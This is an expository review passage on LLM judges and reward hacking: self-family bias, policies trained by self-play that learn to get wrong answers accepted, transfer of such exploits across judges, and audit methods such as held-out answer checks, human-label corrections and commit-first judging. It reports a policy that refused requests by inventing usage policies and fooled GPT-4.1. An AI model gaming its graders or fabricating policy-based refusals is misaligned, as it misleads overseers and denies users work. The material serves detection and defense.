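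Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by holding the responses fixed and changing the judge. They tested whether, for example, a Qwen judge supported another Qwen model's responses more often than judges from other families did. In all four families they tested, judges from the same family supported the responses more often, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler measure, which compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, had put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. Most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote better responses than Yi. With the corrected measure, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

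Hiding the writer's name doesn't remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with names hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. Judges also favoured answers by related models about as much as their own.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Wataoka and colleagues found that models overrated text they would have been likely to write, whether or not they had written it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, accounting for how predictable each response was to the judge reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

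A judge can also favour a similar model from another family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one case within a family, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

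### Mistakes that spread from one judge to another

Those measurements used outputs that had not been optimized to score well with a judge. To see what such optimization does, Zhou had other models grade the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after self-play. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each grader accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
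| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from one of three runs. Averaged over all three runs, the unanimous panel's rate rose from 44% to 65%. In the run shown, requiring all three judges to agree was little better than using Llama alone, because the other two judges accepted most of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. At these rates, about 69% of the answers that all three judges approved were wrong before training, and about 77% afterwards.

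Zhou then rewarded the policy only for answers that the whole panel accepted. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after. It belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members, so this result doesn't show how an unrelated judge would have done. Training against Llama alone left a judge–truth gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 on the same problems when the policy judged itself. Llama was stricter from the start, which may explain part of the difference.

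In the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, the policies that learned to exploit the judge also fooled a second judge more often. Zhou had Qwen3-4B regrade the answers from three runs. In the two where Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers had risen, Qwen's acceptance of them rose too, from 35% to 62% and 64%. In the third, where Gemma had not become easier to fool, Qwen's rate fell slightly to 31%.

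Judges can share blind spots even before any such training. Two Qwen models and Gemma graded programs written by an untrained policy, and they unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong ones, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Requiring unanimity did help here, since the strictest judge alone accepted 25.7%. Two of the judges were from the same family, so a more varied panel might have done better.

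Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less transfer between model families. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school-level mathematics problems, using a separate, fixed judge for each run, and then showed the wrong answers that had fooled the judge to Llama-3.2-3B. Wang measured transfer as the rise in Llama's false-positive rate, as a share of the gap between its original rate and 100%. For answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, the rise was 5% of the gap with one policy, and the rate fell with the other. For answers that had fooled two larger Qwen judges, the rise was between 7% and 36%, although some of the highest figures include correct answers misread as wrong. By the same rough measure, the rise in Zhou's experiment was about 17% for Llama and 65% for Gemma. Perhaps a weak judge has many flaws that other judges don't share, which a policy can exploit,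 while the flaws left in a stronger judge are more widely shared.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a second judge caught one kind of failure and missed another. They trained small judges on the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the small judges. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the policy's score from that judge rose while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the small judge reasoned first, the policy learned to write deceptive outputs that gpt-oss-120b also rated highly. The two judges probably shared some weakness, because the small one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. But the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the small judge. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, one of these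 policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Why a voting rule may not help

Zhou argues that combining verdicts cannot remove a blind spot that all the judges share. The argument assumes that wrong answers vary in plausibility, that every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and that nothing else links the judges' verdicts. It covers any monotone voting rule, meaning one where changing a judge's vote from "reject" to "accept" can never make the panel reject an answer it would have accepted. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. Under any such rule, the panel is also more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, and if every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too.

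Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of implausible wrong answers and 80% of plausible ones. Training replaces a mixture of the two with only plausible wrong answers.

| Rule for accepting | Wrong answers accepted when half are plausible | Wrong answers accepted when all are plausible |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 50% | 80% |
| At least two of three accept | 50% | 90% |
| All three accept | 26% | 51% |

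Three fully independent judges that each accepted half of the wrong answers would unanimously accept only 12.5% of them, rather than 26%. A policy can defeat a unanimous panel the same way it defeats a single judge, but in this example the panel still accepts fewer wrong answers than a single judge, both before and after training. However, requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers.

The assumption that one signal drives all the judges looks too strong. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.20 between small open judges. If both groups responded linearly to a single signal, the correlation between a frontier judge and an open one would be about √(0.42 × 0.20) = 0.29, but the measured value was 0.07. The groups' different error rates could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Hossain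 and colleagues also distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup, and no fixed voting rule they tested worked best for both. Wang found weak transfer from the smallest Qwen judge to Llama, which is further evidence against a single signal.

If judges respond to different signals, one may keep rejecting answers that fool the others. A panel of very different judges therefore has a better chance of breaking the loop than Zhou's argument implies. It could still fail, since the policy trained against Zhou's panel learned to satisfy judges from three families at once. Hossain and colleagues also measured their low correlation on ordinary responses, and a policy trained against both kinds of judge might find the weaknesses they share.

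### Where several models do help

The evidence for using a different judge is stronger when the generator doesn't train on the judge's verdicts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. It measured a judge's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the generator's ordinary accuracy. This is how much a system would improve if it could keep generating answers, without limit, until the judge accepted one. Judges from another model family generally brought the largest improvement, and models judging themselves brought the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

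Ensembles have also been used in training. Two 2023 papers, one by Thomas Coste and colleagues and one by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, as Zhou notes. In translation, choosing outputs with several metrics worked better than choosing with one.

RLER, which pools the answers of two or more policies, succeeded for a different reason. Its policies produce their own answers rather than grade one they are shown. A panel of graders can accept a wrong answer because it looks right to all of them, and many wrong answers may look that way. In RLER, a wrong answer wins only if it is the one the policies reach most often. Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't change the final answer, so it doesn't increase agreement, and Zhou's argument about plausibility doesn't apply.

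The policies can still reach the same wrong answer, especially since they start as copies of one model. Tan and colleagues found that training the copies on different questions kept them more diverse than dividing the responses to each question between them. When the pool's most common answer was wrong, the rewards had an average error of 65.5% if training used every response. RLER's limit on doubtful majority answers reduced it to 50.5%, which is still high.

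## How can the loop be detected?

To detect a self-confirming loop, developers need evidence that the steering has not influenced, such as human labels, known answers, a judge that took no part in the steering, or a saved set of past failures. Agreement among a panel of judges can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### A small audit

Suppose a judge passes 90% of the outputs a system returns. The developers pick 200 at random from all the returned outputs, passed or rejected, and check each by hand. They find that 120 (60%) are correct, so the judge–truth gap is about 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

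A different sample of 200 outputs would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of the accuracy estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 0.035. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the gap is 0.30 ± 0.07. Uncertainty in the pass rate adds almost nothing to this margin if the judge has scored thousands of outputs. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

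The judge's verdicts on the same 200 outputs help to explain the gap.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 116 | 66 | 182 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge accepts 97% of correct outputs and 83% of wrong ones, so its discrimination is only 0.14. These figures apply to the system's outputs in general only if the sample is random. Checking only the outputs that users complained about, for example, would exaggerate the gap.

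A gap of 0.30 doesn't prove that there is a loop, because a lenient judge can overrate outputs it never influenced.

### Comparing steered and unsteered outputs

The developers can find out how much of the gap comes from steering by repeating the audit on outputs the judge did not steer. Depending on the system, these could be single samples instead of the best of 16, first drafts instead of revisions, or answers from the model before training.

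Suppose the judge passes 70% of the unsteered outputs, and 55% of a random sample of 200 are correct. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is then 15 percentage points without steering and 30 with it, so steering has added 15 points, give or take 10. Measured accuracy rose by 5 points, also give or take 10, so the audit can't show whether steering improved the outputs. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 labels per group, or fewer if both groups answered the same questions, because differences in difficulty would then largely cancel out.

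Zhou's code experiment exposed the loop this way, measuring the gap both for single programs and for programs chosen from 16 candidates. When the judge steers outputs through training, another training run that rewards correct answers, like Zhou's exact-match control, can show whether the judge's verdicts or the training method caused the change.

The outside measure must not share the flaw that steering exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three frontier models compared a policy trained on medical questions with the original model. With the training rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, so a comparison that reused the rubric would have suggested that training had helped. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training,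 but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The starting model is also a poor baseline if an earlier round of training used the same judge, because its outputs would already show some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

### Tracking a held-out answer check

Where questions have known answers, a program can do the checking, and developers can repeat the audit throughout training at little cost. Zhou's version, the hidden-anchor audit, works as follows:

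1. The developers set aside questions with known answers. They never show the answers to the judge or use them as a reward.
2. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same questions, and the developers record both the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy.
3. They also record how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.
4. They investigate if the pass rate rises and accuracy does not.

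A single gap may reflect only a lenient judge, so the trend matters more. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap grew from 0.51 to 0.74 in two rounds. An audit with few questions can miss small changes. At an accuracy of 20%, the margin of error is about seven points with the 128 questions Zhou used for some audits and about two points with the full 1,319-question test.

Zhou also uses the check before training as a warning. Multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate gives the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. This share was about half in the main experiment. When Llama-3.1-8B judged itself, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and training inflated its pass rate less.

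The timing of the checks matters too, because policies find a judge's weaknesses at very different speeds. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, policies began exploiting them at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature the judge favoured was already common in good answers, possibly because ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good work. In two of the eight settings, the policy did not learn to exploit the bias during the run.

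An answer key can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a check on arithmetic gives little information about essays. OpenAI describes a broader version of the held-out check on its alignment blog. It used reinforcement learning to make a model more truthful and more open to correction, and the model improved on new scenarios of the kind used in training. OpenAI considered it more important to test whether the gains carried over to independent evaluations of deception, honesty, sycophancy and reward hacking, which used different domains, tasks and grading procedures. Changing the grading procedure is useful because the same judge would still miss the same kinds of errors in answers to new questions.

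### A judge kept out of all steering

When a task has no answer key, another learned judge can serve as the outside measure. It should have no part in choosing outputs, filtering training data, picking checkpoints or labelling examples for the judge used in training.

Every 25 training steps, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* identified the rubric criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. The paper calls this share the exploitation rate, and it reflects what training has recently taught the policy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

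The panel's judgements agreed with those of human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also supported the panel's findings. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

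Because running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, the paper also tested a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. This signal closely tracked the panel's score within each run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. However, it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. Each configuration had only one training run.

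An outside judge misses the training judge's blind spots when it shares them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues planted a bias that rewarded self-praise, and the policy's score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, which is scored by a language model, the policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for a policy trained without the planted bias.

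In a more extreme case, Liu and colleagues trained deceptive models that also fooled GPT-4.1. The models learned to refuse a request by claiming that it broke a usage policy, invent a policy to fit, and then declare the refusal appropriate. A person reading a few of the responses would probably have noticed the problem at once, so an outside judge works best when people also read some of them.

Testing the judge before using it to train a policy would not have been enough either. After fine-tuning, the judges that reasoned before scoring and the judges that scored directly agreed with the reference judge about equally on ordinary outputs, but they produced very different policies.

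### Correcting the judge's average with human labels

The small audit estimated accuracy from the 200 human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference combines such labels with the judge's verdicts on all the other outputs. For a judge that only passes or fails outputs, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as

estimated accuracy = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − average of (judge's verdict − human label) on labelled outputs

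A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the audit, the judge passed 91% of the 200 labelled outputs and people passed 60%, so the judge's average error was 0.31. The corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.31 = 0.59.

This estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is, if people accurately label a random sample of the outputs in question. Unlike Lee and colleagues' correction, it doesn't rely on stable error rates, and Chen and colleagues prove that its margin of error is smaller than that correction's in large samples.

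The method saves few labels when the judge is bad. If the judge has scored very many outputs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

variance = (share of verdicts that are wrong − average error²) ÷ number of human labels

In the audit, 70 of the judge's 200 verdicts were wrong, so the variance is (0.35 − 0.31²)/200 and the margin of error is 0.07, no better than with the human labels alone. If the judge had accepted only 8 of the 80 wrong outputs and rejected only 6 of the 120 correct ones, the margin would be about 0.04, which would take nearly 700 human labels without the judge. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, but it would reduce the margin in the audit by only about 0.002.

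Even a few human labels can change a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a student tests a plain-writing feature with a judge that favours long answers. The feature makes answers shorter, so the judge finds no benefit. After the student labels 15 random answers with the feature and 15 without it, the corrected result shows that the feature helps. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the same approach to search results, for cases where people label individual documents but quality is measured over a whole query.

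Each system needs its own labels. In one of the biology comparisons where Fiedler's shared correction favoured the wrong model, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

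A steered policy should count as a new system for this purpose, so labels collected before a round of training can't be used to correct the scores after it. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge's discrimination is low.

### Rescoring known failures

A pass rate can also rise because the judge has changed. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the judge's prompt. A surplus of "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal surplus of "no" examples had no comparable effect.

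Rescoring a stored set of outputs whenever the judge's model, prompt or examples change would reveal changes in how it scores. The outputs are the same each time, so any consistent shift in their scores comes from the judge. The set should include good outputs as well as known failures. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that revising a judge's prompt to correct known failures can break cases it used to handle well.

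Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how well a fixed set of failures predicts what a policy will exploit. They measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, including a single opening brace and the bare words "Thought process:", across 471 mathematics problems. Although the judges were given the correct answers, one accepted the brace on 63% of problems. That judge scored 97.9% on an ordinary accuracy test, while the model it was trained from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate model in only one.

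Knowing what the judge accepts is only half of the prediction, because training can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated each pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate for the pattern

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge only 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so training should amplify the more common pattern first.

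In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a pattern, it always started with the one that had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs. Exposure didn't predict what happened later, and in several runs a pattern with low initial exposure eventually displaced the first.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's training data. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of them, and policies trained without the planted examples exploited none within 300 steps. A natural loophole could therefore take longer to appear, and a fixed set can't reveal it if nobody has recorded it.

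It also can't detect what Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the outputs it receives have changed. Their system collects human feedback on recent cases and can revise the judge's prompt when the average error exceeds a threshold. Their experiments used existing human ratings in place of this feedback, but feedback from real users would be sparser and noisier.

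### When a detector becomes a reward

A detector used as a reward is no longer an independent check, because steering favours outputs that pass it, including those that pass because of its flaws. A high score then no longer shows that the problem has gone. When Zhou rewarded a policy for satisfying a panel of three judges, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%.

A good detector can also be a good reward. Unit tests are usually a better reward than a judge's opinion of the code, but a system trained to pass them needs other tests, or a human reader, to show that its programs work.

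Milder uses of a check, such as choosing which checkpoint to release, also weaken it. Suppose developers test 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 60%, using 200 fresh labels for each, and release the one with the highest measured accuracy. That measurement will be about 6.5 points too high on average, for the same reason that the winner in best-of-N has an inflated score. Labelling a new sample from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

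### Why a perfect checker can fail its audit

Systems often have a separate checker for each requirement. A natural way to monitor a checker is to test whether its scores on fresh outputs from the current policy predict overall success. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this test can become less informative as the policy improves.

In one experiment, a policy answers GSM8K arithmetic problems. A response succeeds if its answer is in a box (F) and correct (M). The checker tests only for the box. Its AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

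Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F, which here means boxed but incorrect answers. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the AUC when the failures are all unboxed answers, which are the ones the checker is supposed to catch. A_cross is the AUC when they are all boxed but incorrect. A perfect box checker always scores a success above an unboxed answer, so A_own is 1. It gives the same score to every boxed answer, right or wrong, so A_cross is ½. Substituting these values gives

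AUC = 1 − q/2

Suppose that 84 of 100 failures are unboxed and 16 are boxed but incorrect. A perfect checker for boxes ranks every success above the 84 unboxed failures and ties it with the 16 boxed ones, so its AUC is 0.84 + 0.08 = 0.92. After training, only 4 of 100 failures are unboxed and 96 are boxed but incorrect. The AUC is now 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52, almost the same as guessing, although the checker has not changed.

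These match the values of q in the experiment, 0.16 before training and 0.96 after. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the share of full successes from 30% to 65%. The AUC of a learned box checker fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although the checker was still 99.5% accurate on unboxed answers. Cieślak and Łubiński call this on-policy audit collapse, because the test uses the current policy's outputs.

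Knowing q isn't enough to make the test informative. If q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC, the result is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1. For example, with q at 0.96 and an AUC of 0.52, the checker might catch every unboxed answer or none.

A low AUC can also indicate a real problem. In another experiment, a generator of engine designs learned to exploit a checker that estimated whether each design was feasible. The checker gave the generator's designs a 99.99% chance of being feasible, but only 1.8% were. The overall AUC can't distinguish this case from a healthy checker judging the outputs of a better policy.

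### When the audit prefers a worse checker

If developers use this test to choose between checkers, it can favour the wrong one. Suppose one checker is better at catching failures of F, but a second happens to pick up information about M. Let Δ_own be the first checker's lead in A_own and Δ_cross the second checker's lead in A_cross. The test prefers the second checker when q is greater than

q* = Δ_own/(Δ_own + Δ_cross)

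Cieślak and Łubiński call this audit inversion. They demonstrated it on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with emotions. A comment counted as a success if it showed neither annoyance (F) nor gratitude (M). One checker was trained only to recognise annoyance, and the other added a score for gratitude.

| Checker | A_own | A_cross | AUC against overall success | AUC for detecting annoyance |
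|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance only | 0.665 | 0.238 | 0.442 | 0.679 |
| Annoyance and gratitude | 0.589 | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.570 |

The threshold q* is 0.076/(0.076 + 0.527), or 0.126. In the real comments q was 0.522, so the test strongly favored the checker that was worse at detecting annoyance. The specialist's A_cross may be low because grateful comments seem to show even less annoyance than ordinary ones, so the specialist scores them above the successes.

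Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude as the second condition after looking at several emotions. With disapproval instead, the two checkers were almost tied. The GoEmotions result therefore shows that inversion can occur in natural text, but not how common it is. In the engine experiment, even a perfect feasibility checker scored lower than an imperfect one (0.515 versus 0.532). There was no inversion on GSM8K, where the perfect box checker scored slightly higher than the learned one.

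### Damage from retraining

Developers who see the AUC fall may retrain the checker on recent outputs, which can damage a checker that was working. Because the policy has learned to meet the checker's condition, few recent outputs fail it, and the checker has few failures to learn from. If the training labels record overall success, the checker also learns to predict overall success instead of its own condition.

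To measure the damage, Cieślak and Łubiński had language models design signal-processing pipelines for electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. F required the pipeline to be valid and stay within limits on delay, computation and memory, while M concerned its usefulness. They retrained checkers on outputs from policies that had learned to respect the limits, then tested the checkers on outputs from before the policies were trained to do so. The table gives the AUC for detecting pipelines that break the limits, for two generators and two types of checker.

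| Checker | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained with correct labels for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Correct labels plus old outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on overall success damaged the checker in all four cases, and the damage carried over to pipelines generated by Gemma, which was not used in the retraining. The AUC that had prompted the retraining rose in two cases and fell in two. Correct labels prevented most but not all of the damage.

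Checkers that had been retrained on overall success also led the system to select worse pipelines. When they screened candidates for best-of-16, the selected pipelines broke the limits 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often than with the original checkers. The rate with the original checkers was about 15%, almost all of it unavoidable because some sets of 16 contained no acceptable pipeline. A rule that retrained a checker whenever its AUC fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four original checkers, even though they were still perfect at their own task.

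### Preserving old failures

Mixing in an equal number of outputs from the original generator prevented all the damage (last row of the table). A test on GoEmotions suggests that the old failures matter more than the extra data. With only eight annoyed comments left in its training data, a checker had an AUC of 0.545 for detecting annoyance. Adding 80 random comments raised the AUC to 0.550, because only four or five of them were annoyed. Adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606, and using all 303 raised it to 0.679.

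Using old failures also fixes the audit. The simplest method is to test the checker directly on outputs that fail its own condition. Finding these among recent failures takes more labeling as q grows. To find 100, people would have to label about 120 failures at q = 0.16 and 2,500 at q = 0.96.

With stored failures of both kinds, developers can instead build two test sets with known values of q and solve for A_own. For example, if the AUC is 0.90 at q = 0.2 and 0.60 at q = 0.8, then

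A_own = (0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.60)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 1

The checker therefore still catches all the failures it is meant to catch. This calculation requires each kind of failure to look the same in both sets, so it can give a wrong answer if two versions of the policy are used instead of two constructed sets.

The collapse affects only checkers that are responsible for one condition but are tested against overall success on the current policy's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing product combines this test with automatic retraining. They ran the retraining experiments with small checkers, so the size of the damage to a language-model judge is unknown.

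### The methods compared

The methods rely on different outside evidence, so one can often cover what another misses.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out answer check over time | Questions with known answers that the judge never sees and training never uses | A pass rate that rises without accuracy | Faulty reasoning behind right answers, and tasks unlike the test questions |
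| Steered and unsteered outputs compared | The same system without steering, and an outside measure for both | How much of the gap steering added | Effects of earlier steering on the baseline, and flaws in the outside measure |
| Judge kept out of all steering | A second judge, preferably with different weaknesses | Growing disagreement between judges, even on open-ended work | Blind spots that both judges share |
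| Judge's average corrected with human labels | Accurate labels for a random sample of each system's outputs | Average quality, with a margin of error | Which unlabelled outputs are wrong, and any change after the labelling |
| Fixed set of known failures | Stored outputs with trusted labels | Whether a change to the judge has altered its verdicts | New kinds of failure, and drift caused by new outputs |
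| Checker tested on failures of its own condition | Old or deliberately collected failures of that condition | Whether the checker still does its own job | Failures unlike the stored ones, and flaws in other checkers |

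## Which changes weaken the loop, and what do they cost?

A self-confirming loop needs a judge with a blind spot and a procedure that produces more of whatever the judge scores highly. It lasts as long as no outside result contradicts the judge. Maximin search and updates tied to the original policy change the procedure to limit how far steering can amplify a mistake. Commit-first judging addresses the blind spot by changing what the judge must do before giving a verdict.

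### Making the judge answer first

Zhou gave one judge, Qwen3-4B, three different instructions for grading the self-play policy's answers to GSM8K problems.

| Instruction | What the judge sees | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Check: solve the problem, score the answer, and reject it if uncertain | Question and candidate | 71.9% |
| Commit first: write down an answer, then accept the candidate only if it matches | Question and candidate | 1.2% |
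| Solve blind: answer the question, with acceptance only if the candidate matches | Question only | 1.2% before self-play, 1.0% after |

The check instruction already told the judge to work the problem out, but did not require it to write down its own result before considering the candidate's. Suppose a neat solution to the coat problem arrives at $72. A judge told to check it may find each step plausible and accept it, while a judge that has to answer first writes $75 and rejects the solution because the answers differ, however convincing it looks.

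Blind solving also accepted 97% of correct answers, for a discrimination of 0.96. The same model's ordinary grading had fallen to 0.06 after self-play. Committing to an answer first raised the discrimination of another judge, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.08 to 0.91. Both models could therefore solve the problems whose wrong answers they had been accepting.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of events, but commit-first judging also replaces a free score with a matching rule. The GSM8K comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The first two rows of the table come from a 128-question sample, where 1.2% is about one answer. The blind-solving result is more reliable because it covers all 1,319 test questions.

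### The independence bound

Suppose a judge works out its answer without any influence from the candidate, and accepts only if the two match. A wrong candidate can then get through only if the judge has made the same mistake. Every false acceptance requires an error by the judge, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's solving accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on the questions that the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which puts the ceiling at about 7%. The questions that the policy failed may be harder than average. Even if all of the judge's errors fell on them, the ceiling would only rise to about 10%.

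The bound can also be used to test for what Zhou calls anchoring, in which the candidate sways the judge. The check instruction produced a false-positive rate of 71.9%, which is 64.9 percentage points above the ceiling, so those verdicts can't have come from independent solving and matching. Either the candidate influenced the judge's solution or the judge never really produced one. From the excess, Zhou calculates that at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information passed from the candidate to the judge's answer. This calculation assumes that the judge did solve and compare as instructed.

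The test can detect anchoring but can't rule it out, because a judge that solves only 20% of the problems has a ceiling of 80%, and a badly swayed judge could easily stay below that.

The actual rate is usually well under the ceiling because two wrong answers seldom match. They match more often when there are few possible answers. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same option 42% of the time. At that rate, a judge that errs on 30% of the questions would accept about 13% of wrong candidates.

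### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-play loop with blind-solving verdicts as the reward. Across three runs, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With the ordinary judge as the reward, the false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89%.

The reward also held up with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. In two earlier runs, Gemma had learned to exploit its own grading. Qwen accepted 62% and 64% of the resulting wrong answers when it graded them directly, but only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems first. Extra computation may explain some of that difference, since the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and Gemma's ordinary grading was limited to 256.

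The policy's true accuracy did not rise in either experiment. In the one run that Zhou audited on the full test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. Both experiments used short runs, and even exact-match rewards had added only three points in the earlier control.

Like RLER, blind solving prevents an answer from earning more reward just because it looks convincing. But the policy can still gain reward by moving towards the judge's wrong answers. If the policy and the judge are the same model, blind solving resembles majority voting with a single vote, and training could reinforce a consistent mistake in the same way.

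### When the judge can't solve the problem

Two correct programs may have almost no text in common, so exact matching doesn't work for code. In Zhou's best-of-16 experiment, the judge instead sketched an algorithm and then graded the candidate. In a control, the judge had to write a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch. The table shows the judge–truth gap after selection.

| Judge | Ordinary grading | Sketch first | Runnable program first |
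|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap on single programs fell to zero. The remaining 0.227 therefore came from selection, which still picked programs the judge overrated. The smallest judge got worse because it compared the candidates with its own solutions, most of which were wrong.

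The method can also take a lot of compute. Zhou allowed up to 24,576 tokens for each of the judge's solutions. Blind solving can use one solution to judge all 16 candidates, whereas commit-first judging needs a new solution whenever the candidate in the prompt changes.

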